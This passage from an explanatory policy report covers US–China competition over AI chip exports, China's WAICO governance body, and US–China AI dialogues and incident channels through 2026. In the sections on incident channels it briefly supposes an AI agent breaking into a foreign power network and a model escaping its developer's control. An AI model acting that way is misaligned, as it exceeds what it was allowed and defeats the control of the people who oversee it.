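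David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, measures success by market share. He has said the United States will have won if, in five years, most of the world runs on American chips and models, and lost if it runs on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Howard Lutnick made a similar argument when the administration allowed sales of the H20 in 2025.

The second premise is mostly about software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006. It includes ready-made code for the calculations that AI models repeat most often. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace much of this code, find out why its programs now run slowly or crash, and retrain its engineers. Huawei fixes the problems that each company reports, which makes the move easier for the next one.

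Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research. Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year to the company. This is probably the weakest argument for selling to China at the moment. Demand elsewhere for advanced chips exceeds what Nvidia can supply, so the company doesn't depend on China to fund its next design.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes a more cautious case for loosening the controls. It cites James Lewis of CSIS, who found that poorly designed export controls have often backfired. For example, after Congress put commercial satellites under the same controls as weapons in 1999, European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts.

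As its title suggests, the Brookings argument depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, being some way off. If it is decades away, China has plenty of time to build its own chip industry, and it matters more who supplies the rest of the world. But a larger share of the Chinese chip market matters far less than building superintelligence first if that is only a few years away.

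Feith raises perhaps the best objection to selling, which is that chips are only one part of the American AI industry. Nvidia would gain sales, but a Chinese cloud company with a large supply of H200s could train better models and then take customers in Brazil or Indonesia from Google and OpenAI.

Huang's principle of giving America the best chips first is a partial reply, since American developers could still train the most powerful models. It doesn't help much with ordinary customers, many of whom would be happy with a cheaper model that is a year out of date.

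### How the American AI Exports Program works

Selling American AI is much less controversial when the buyers are allies. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exporting American hardware, models and software to friendly countries and, as Feith notes, for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. The Plan therefore offers little support for selling chips to China, although the administration reversed its policy on the H20 that same month.

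On the day the Plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a foreign buyer needs to use AI. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists chips and servers, AI models, security software, data systems and cloud services among the contents. Few companies sell all of these, so companies apply as consortia. The department issued its call for proposals on 1 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026).

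A chipmaker, a cloud company, a model developer and a firm that makes software for detecting crop disease could submit a single package to sell to African governments. Officials would check that the application is complete and then decide whether promoting the package is in the national interest. If they approved it, it would join what the Department of Commerce calls a "menu" that American representatives will offer to foreign buyers. The department also plans a second kind of consortium, which companies could form to pursue one deal. It would need to supply only the parts that buyer wants.

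The main benefits are federal loans, government investment and faster export licensing, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025), which described the plans before the launch. Diplomats would also help sell the packages. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said the aim was for the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the Department of Commerce.

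Approval doesn't exempt a package from export controls. Under the November 2026 rule, an Indonesian company that buys an approved package will still need a licence for the chips. BIS, which decides on the licence, is part of the Commerce Department, which is also promoting the sale.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That number suggests American sellers are interested, but it is weak evidence of how many foreign governments want to buy. Anthropic also supports promoting American AI abroad, so the programme has backing from people who strongly oppose selling chips to China.

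### Where the two camps agree and disagree

Both camps think the United States should lead in AI and should decide on its own what China may buy. Amodei would like democracies to coordinate their controls, but he wouldn't give Beijing a say in them. Huang says "the U.S. government sets policy" and Nvidia's job is to comply. The two camps disagree about how fast China could replace American chips and how much it matters which software Chinese developers use.

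The most serious objection to denial is that controls may speed up Huawei's progress, giving the United States a few years' lead but creating a strong permanent competitor. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that Beijing wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. He says selling chips to China would "subsidize" its effort to replace them, not prevent it.

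Feith's examples show that China would try to replace American chips with or without the controls. Controls on chips could still speed up that effort, because Huawei gains customers when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia. But restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Denying China both chips and machines is therefore easier to defend than denying it chips alone.

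Beijing's reluctance to import the chips is a bigger problem for the case for selling them. In December 2025, days after Trump approved H200 sales, Sacks said China was rejecting the chip because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Beijing has since delayed imports and steered state-funded data centres towards domestic chips. Huawei is getting a protected market even though Washington is willing to license the H200. Washington can't keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips if their government won't let them buy enough.

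Anthropic adds that selling American chips to China could help Huawei abroad, because Huawei would have more of its own chips to export if Chinese companies could use American ones. Huang predicts the opposite. Who is right depends on whether Huawei is short of chips or customers. It currently seems to be short of chips, since Chinese developers complain that they can't get enough computing power.

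The camps also disagree about software. According to Analytics India Magazine, Amodei accepts that spreading American technology abroad can make sense for products such as network equipment, but he considers AI too powerful to treat the same way. He does not think keeping Chinese developers dependent on CUDA would justify helping them build powerful AI.

The dependence may also be weaker than claimed. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Large developers with good engineers can evidently leave CUDA when they have a reason to, and AI that writes code makes switching easier. Universities and small companies probably depend on CUDA more, but the Chinese developers that worry Washington most are large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can afford to switch.

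### How each camp judges the current mixture

The Trump administration's current policy combines parts of both positions. It licenses sales of the H200 to China but withholds the newer Blackwell chips and limits remote access.

Supporters of denial mostly dislike the H200 decision. Amodei told Bloomberg in January that it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, called it "nuts". Amodei's comparison conveys how much military importance he expects AI to have, though it is hard to take literally because Chinese companies also use these chips for shopping recommendations and customer service.

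Feith is more measured and acknowledges that the licence terms for the H200 are fairly strict. But he objects that the administration has opened up sales while still insisting that the very best chips are off limits. He thinks Beijing's resistance may explain the lack of deliveries by April as much as American discipline does. He wants Congress to write the limits into law through the AI OVERWATCH Act. He also supports the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to add technical ways of detecting when their products reach forbidden buyers.

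The mixture is close to what Huang says he wants, because Nvidia can apply to sell an older chip in China while American customers get the newest ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also defended it in November, saying "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But about a week later, Kevin Hassett, another of Trump's economic advisers, said the government would tighten the controls if advanced chips had reached China and promised stricter procedures for sales of the next generation, as Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

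Huang has since told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang told the committee that no company could stop it alone. His admission matters beyond Nvidia, because the compromise of selling China older chips preserves an American lead only if the newer ones stay out.

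The compromise will also come under pressure as chips improve. Because the performance limit for sales to China is a fixed number, the best chip China can legally buy will fall further behind Nvidia's best with every new generation. Supporters of denial want to keep the limit where it is. Nvidia will have a growing reason to ask for a higher one, since Chinese buyers will have less use for an H200 as Huawei's chips improve.

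## China's case: equal access, self-reliance and governance through the United Nations

China's government rejects the assumption, shared by both camps in Washington, that the United States is entitled to decide which chips China can buy. It tells other countries that access to AI is a right and that all countries should help write the rules. It also tells its own companies to stop depending on American chips, for reasons that would hold even if Washington approved every export licence.

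### Equal rights and national security

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping announced in the same week of October 2023 that BIS tightened its chip controls. China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and groups of countries that obstruct others' development. The Initiative doesn't name any country, but these objections fairly describe the American export controls and Dutch and Japanese cooperation with them.

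The UN General Assembly declared development a right in 1986, with the United States casting the only vote against. The declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't oblige any country to sell a particular product. An equal right to develop AI could mean that other countries must not stop China from building its own industry, or that they must sell China what it needs. The second reading is hard to defend, since no government accepts a duty to sell advanced technology to a military rival. But American controls on chipmaking machines conflict even with the first, because their purpose is to keep China from making its own chips.

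China also complains that Washington calls too many things a security threat. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Almost any advanced technology has some military use, so a government that treats military use as sufficient grounds for restriction can restrict almost all of it. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company that makes homework software, just as it would to rent them to a weapons laboratory. The day after Washington announced that rule, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control people in others, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export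 restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

BIS reasonably answers that the homework company could use the same chips to train a model that finds software flaws, and nobody outside the data centre would know. Chinese officials face the same difficulty with magnets, and in October 2025 they responded by claiming authority over them worldwide. Beijing also defines national security very broadly, and since 2014 its official doctrine has extended the term to the economy, culture and technology, among other fields.

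In June 2026, MOFCOM's spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and urged it to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November the ministry repeated the accusation and added that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One obvious countermeasure would be to let China's suspended rare-earth rules take effect in January.

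### Who should write the rules

In 2023 China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on a new international institution to govern AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave more detail in the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the White House's AI Action Plan, which promised technology to friends and denied it to adversaries. The Chinese plan calls for countries to remove "technology barriers" and make the UN the "main channel" for digital governance. It also calls for existing international bodies to set technical standards and for leading AI countries to help poorer ones with data centres, joint laboratories and training.

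Xi added some specific offers in his 2026 speech. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, set up AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese system for severe-weather warnings. The training offer is modest, at about eight places per country a year if spread evenly over roughly 130 developing countries.

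China's underlying complaint is more persuasive than its offers. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government in Kenya or Laos has almost no influence over how they use it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who also spoke in Shanghai, said a handful of countries or companies couldn't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

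China's position also covers safety. The 2023 Initiative calls for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that she believes this was the first time he had publicly raised that risk for AI in particular. But she doubts that he meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for a preference for domestic technology. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models and mainly regulates their applications.

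### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards. By November the total was 38 countries.

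Most members are in Asia and Africa. The membership includes Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and South Africa, as well as Serbia and Belarus in Europe. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union has joined. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have joined, and their governments have their own reason to listen to Beijing's complaints about American controls, because they are three of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for chip licences.

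WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its own treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is not a UN agency, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece. WAICO's tasks include training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, encouraging open-source development and bringing members' rules and technical standards closer together. None of them involves inspecting a developer or limiting what it may train.

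Each member has a seat on a council, which needs two-thirds of members present to meet. The council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision. Once all 38 countries are full members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough to pass a decision. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The council can also accept money from companies and individuals.

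China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to do so, the foreign ministry told Xinhua three days later. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras worries about this low threshold, because if only three countries ratify, two of them could hold a meeting and make decisions for an organisation with "World" in its name.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles and use them to influence talks at the UN. That is possible, but China is the only member with developers near the frontier, so binding rules would cover DeepSeek but not OpenAI, and Beijing has little reason to want that. WAICO is more likely to influence technical standards and sales. A ministry in Zambia that trains its staff on Chinese models and writes its purchasing standards with Chinese help will probably buy Chinese AI.

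In her contribution to DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a route for moving developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology organisations, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she counts it a success. China also has a good product to offer. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released to coincide with the conference. In August it ranked in the top three on one independent index, and it cost much less to run than its leading American rivals.

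WAICO is in some tension with China's 2023 proposal, which asked for an institution within the UN framework. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin as pointing out that China then founded one outside the UN. Guterres was untroubled and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. Creating a UN agency would have required agreement from countries that don't want one, including the United States. Still, Beijing has far more influence over an organisation it designed and hosts than it would have over a UN agency.

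### A supplier that can cut you off

The argument for self-reliance does not depend on international rules. A developer that trains its models on Nvidia chips will want replacements, software updates and the next generation of hardware. If Washington can block these, the developer's plans depend on Washington even in years when it allows every sale. A reliable supply of good foreign chips can make the problem worse, because it removes the incentive to develop a domestic alternative.

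In an April 2016 speech on internet policy, Xi said that relying on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger, and compared a company that depends on foreign parts to a house built on someone else's foundations. Two years later, the United States barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE shut down its main operations within weeks, and recovered only because Trump agreed to lift the ban. Washington saw the ban as punishment for a repeat offender, but Beijing concluded from it that an American official could close a large Chinese company with one order.

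Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025 strengthened the case for self-reliance. That April, Xi told the Politburo that China should build its own AI hardware and software, including advanced chips. Howard Lutnick had said openly that selling chips to China was meant to keep its developers dependent, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse them. The Financial Times reported that senior officials in Beijing found his remarks insulting. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July, it pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking devices in exported chips.

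Self-reliance holds Chinese developers back in the short term, though, because they are already short of computing power and domestic chips may take years to make up the difference. A government can accept a few bad years in return for safety later, but a company such as ByteDance has to compete with this year's models. Chinese developers still want to buy the H200, so officials have to ration it. The argument for self-reliance therefore supports building a domestic industry better than it supports leaving 600,000 usable chips in Hong Kong, since those chips would keep working even if Washington never approved another sale.

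The same reasoning applies to China's own customers. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute warns that countries which adopt Chinese AI may come to depend on Chinese cloud services, security software and training, which would give Beijing lasting political leverage over them. Open-weight models reduce this risk because China cannot take back a model that users have already downloaded, though it can restrict later versions. Arcesati notes press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, and the draft export catalogue of October 2026 shows that it is willing to restrict other AI technology.

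In an April 2020 speech, later published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, Xi called for supply chains that China controls itself. He also wanted foreign industries to depend more on China, to deter other countries from cutting off supplies to China. This strategy is sensible for a government that fears an embargo, but it is difficult to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative, in which China opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply.

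### Are China's own controls defensive?

Critics say Beijing praises shared rules while imposing its own export bans. China replies that it is only responding to US actions. When MOFCOM restricted trade with 56 American companies and business units in June 2026, it said the Pentagon's list had left China with "no choice but to take countermeasures". The order of events supports this claim in several cases, but not all.

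| Chinese measure | What came before it | Does it fit China's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | New US chip controls, one day earlier | Yes |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | New US tariffs, two days earlier | Partly, since buyers in every country need them |
| Licences for foreign-made products with Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | The US affiliates rule, ten days earlier | Partly, for the same reason |
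| Watch-listing of 20 Japanese organisations (February 2026) | Remarks on Taiwan by Japan's prime minister | No |
| Measures against 56 American companies and units (June 2026) | The Pentagon's update of the 1260H List, two weeks earlier | Yes |
| Draft limits on exporting 23 AI technologies (October 2026) | No obvious American trigger | Unclear, since MOFCOM gave safety reasons |

China also used its minerals to pressure other countries well before the chip controls. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for weeks, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Even where Washington clearly moved first, China's response often reached far beyond the United States. German and South Korean manufacturers ran short of magnets in 2025, though they had done nothing to provoke the response. If the October 2025 rules had taken effect, they would have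 been a clear case of the long-arm jurisdiction that Guo complained about a year later.

China's record of accepting outside rulings is better than critics sometimes acknowledge. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against its export quotas and duties on rare earths, and China dropped them the following year. In December 2022 China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO. The United States argued that national security was not for the WTO to judge, and the complaint stalled. China has since justified its own export licensing requirements on national security grounds, which makes them much harder to challenge than the old quotas.

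### Rules that bind very little

The other criticism is that Beijing likes UN forums because they can't force it to do anything. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and China has a veto in the Security Council. Magliveras says the current UN initiatives, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, cannot produce binding rules either. China doesn't ask for much more in its own texts. In the 2023 Initiative it wants decisions by consensus, a "gradual approach" and full respect for differences between countries' policies, all of which a government could accept without changing what it does.

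Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that most of the world has no frontier AI laboratory, and that China's offers to protect countries from exclusion probably carry more weight there than Washington assumes. But she doubts that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan, for instance, is building a language model on its own data to avoid depending on Chinese ones, and it is hard to imagine Beijing defending its equal right to do so.

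Beijing has so far negotiated over export controls only with Washington. The truce of November 2025 decided when magnet buyers in Germany and Japan would face new Chinese licensing rules, though neither country was a party to it. In September 2026, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and asked for a central UN role in the same answer, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan proposes that an international body review any country's export controls, including China's.

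## The case for an agreement between the two powers

China has a practical reason to negotiate with the United States rather than with every country at once. The two countries have almost all the developers near the frontier and most of the world's compute, so a deal between them could cover most of the risk from advanced AI while requiring only two governments to agree. They have talked about AI on and off since 2023. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to set up a way of warning each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has accepted any limit on the models its companies may build.

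### Two governments, most of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that roughly four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China, and American companies own some of the rest. If both governments enforced the same limit on training, few companies outside their reach would have enough chips to break it.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 that the United States and China should agree on guidelines for the most dangerous uses of AI, and that they had little time to do so.

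A deal could also reduce the pressure to rush. Suppose an American developer wants three months to study a new model that behaves strangely in tests. If it expects a Chinese rival to release something similar in the meantime, it will lose customers by waiting, and Washington may worry about the country's lead. The Chinese developer faces the same problem. Each might accept a delay if it knew the other would too, but neither will trust a competitor's promise, so the assurance has to come from governments.

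Even governments that do not intend to slow down want to avoid misunderstandings. If an AI agent run by an American company malfunctioned and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack by the US government. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. It adds that neither country would benefit if AI gave small groups the means to make biological weapons.

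Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director and one of the best-known Chinese advocates of a deal, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Xiao Junyong makes a similar case in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, and points to the spread of AI into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making.

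Most of these advocates want something much smaller than a treaty on frontier models. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government seems to approve of the general idea. In June 2026 the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

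The argument about compute supports a joint limit on training, because a limit works only if it covers nearly everyone who could break it. The argument doesn't apply to an incident channel, which could be useful even between countries that don't hold most of the world's compute, such as Britain and France.

### The objections

Some American officials fear that talks with China will lead to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). There seems to have been little drift so far, since the two governments have not yet defined an AI incident.

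A better objection is that Beijing may use safety talks to win concessions on chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls. A government with that aim has reason to keep friendly talks going, whatever it thinks about AI safety, because Washington may hesitate to announce a new control just before a summit. Former American officials had already objected to bargaining over national security measures in trade talks.

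Others doubt that the meetings achieve enough to justify the attention they get. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) finds that the May 2026 summit produced few major new deals and predicts that future talks will manage tensions rather than resolve the main conflicts. That is a fair description of the results, but the main purpose of an incident channel is to manage tensions.

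The coverage argument also has limits. Washington and Beijing can't take back open-weight models that people elsewhere have already downloaded. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more countries will be able to train models that only American and Chinese companies can train today. A deal between the two powers would work best on the largest new models, and for a limited time.

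### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at a summit in California on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The following April, the two countries' foreign ministers confirmed that a first meeting would go ahead, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported. The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

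According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the talks as a way to manage specific risks. China treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier talks on climate change.

China also complained at the Geneva meeting about American restrictions on its AI industry, while the American side raised China's misuse of AI. They issued no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation and now works for Anthropic, told the Senate in 2025 how much chip controls mattered. He evidently considers supporting talks compatible with opposing chip sales.

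The most concrete result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts. The statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check compliance.

The Lima understanding is also narrow. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that informs it. An AI system could still wrongly detect incoming missiles in satellite images, and a president would then make a decision based on that error. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks the two sides should look for red lines that both can accept. Sun Chenghao, another scholar at the centre, wants to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain.

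The Geneva talks had no second round. As Xiao Qian points out, the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue, while models improved enormously.

### The Busan truce

Trump's first bargain with Xi in his second term concerned trade. They met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after their officials had worked out most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur. China agreed to suspend its new rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend its affiliates rule for the Entity List. Trump also halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

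Both governments gave up measures that were only weeks old, so the truce largely restored the situation of early September. The older chip controls and China's licensing requirements for seven rare earths stayed in place.

The truce contained no commitment on AI safety. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's best line at the time. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders might meet four times in 2026. Both sides were trying to preserve what Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025) called a "fragile trade truce".

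### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. American media reported that the planned topics were AI systems that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government. Neither government confirmed the list, according to The Wire China. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

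The United States and China first held the dialogue in September. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) said it took place during their eighth round of economic and trade talks, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Stan, the United States used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

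Trump did not sound ready to agree to new safeguards. On 24 September he said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and preventing its misuse. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, he also said the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Export controls are the obvious example of guarding against China, though Xi didn't mention chips in that passage.

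### One dialogue with two names

After the summit, each government published its own account of what the two had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

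The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese government still called it AI in its announcement the next day. The two passages are otherwise nearly identical. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and Beijing promised it "in" November.

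The two governments use different names but probably mean the same thing for now, since the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than people, which would exclude most incidents involving current models. The difference in names could matter if the two sides ever wrote detailed rules, so a formal agreement would need a definition.

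An agreement would also need to define an incident. The news site Axios noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

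In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI between the United States and China might cover a model that escapes its developer's control, or an agent that attacks another country's infrastructure without orders.

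Governments would have mixed feelings about using such a channel. If an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power network by accident, Washington would want to explain quickly. But if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model on its own computers, Beijing would have to admit a weakness to its main rival by calling, and might prefer to wait. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

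### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than anything in the September texts. Phoenix TV's *美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build the alert channel with China, which suggests the channel was not yet working.

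On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to chips, and they took effect on the day Trump met Xi. The prospect of a summit did not hold off new controls, though Beijing may have hoped it would.

Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control the technology and wouldn't allow it. His remarks don't seem to include a definite commitment.

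Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

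His wording allows very different policies. For example, a commander might launch a swarm of drones and let an AI system choose the targets. Because a human decided to launch the operation, the attack would satisfy a rule against autonomous "major military actions" but break one that requires a human in every military decision. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

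The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about lethal autonomous warfare, makes the question more pressing. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits, so the government could accept a similar limit from a treaty without contradicting itself. But the government has given no sign that Bessent's account changed what the American military may do.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It mentions an agreed "action plan", but for the relationship as a whole.

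The White House doesn't appear to have published a fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one it issued in September, though it did promote an interview Trump gave to Fox News, in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (White House, 2026). The commitments from three years of talks therefore have very different standing.

| Commitment | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Official accounts from both governments |
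| A regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Official texts from both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Official texts from both governments |
| Exchanges on testing models before release (November 2026) | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's interview |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview |

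Beijing may well agree with what Bessent described, since Xi has often called for human control of AI. But if a Chinese general ignored it, Washington would have no document from Beijing to cite.

Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. MOFCOM says the dialogue first met in September, and both governments' texts describe the November session as the "next" exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session, so the leaders' conversation may have been the only exchange that month.

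### What each side traded

The United States has bargained with China over technology controls several times since 2025, but according to the public record it sought concessions on minerals and trade, not AI safety. In the summer of 2025, it lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. The return of H20 sales and the Busan truce followed the same pattern.

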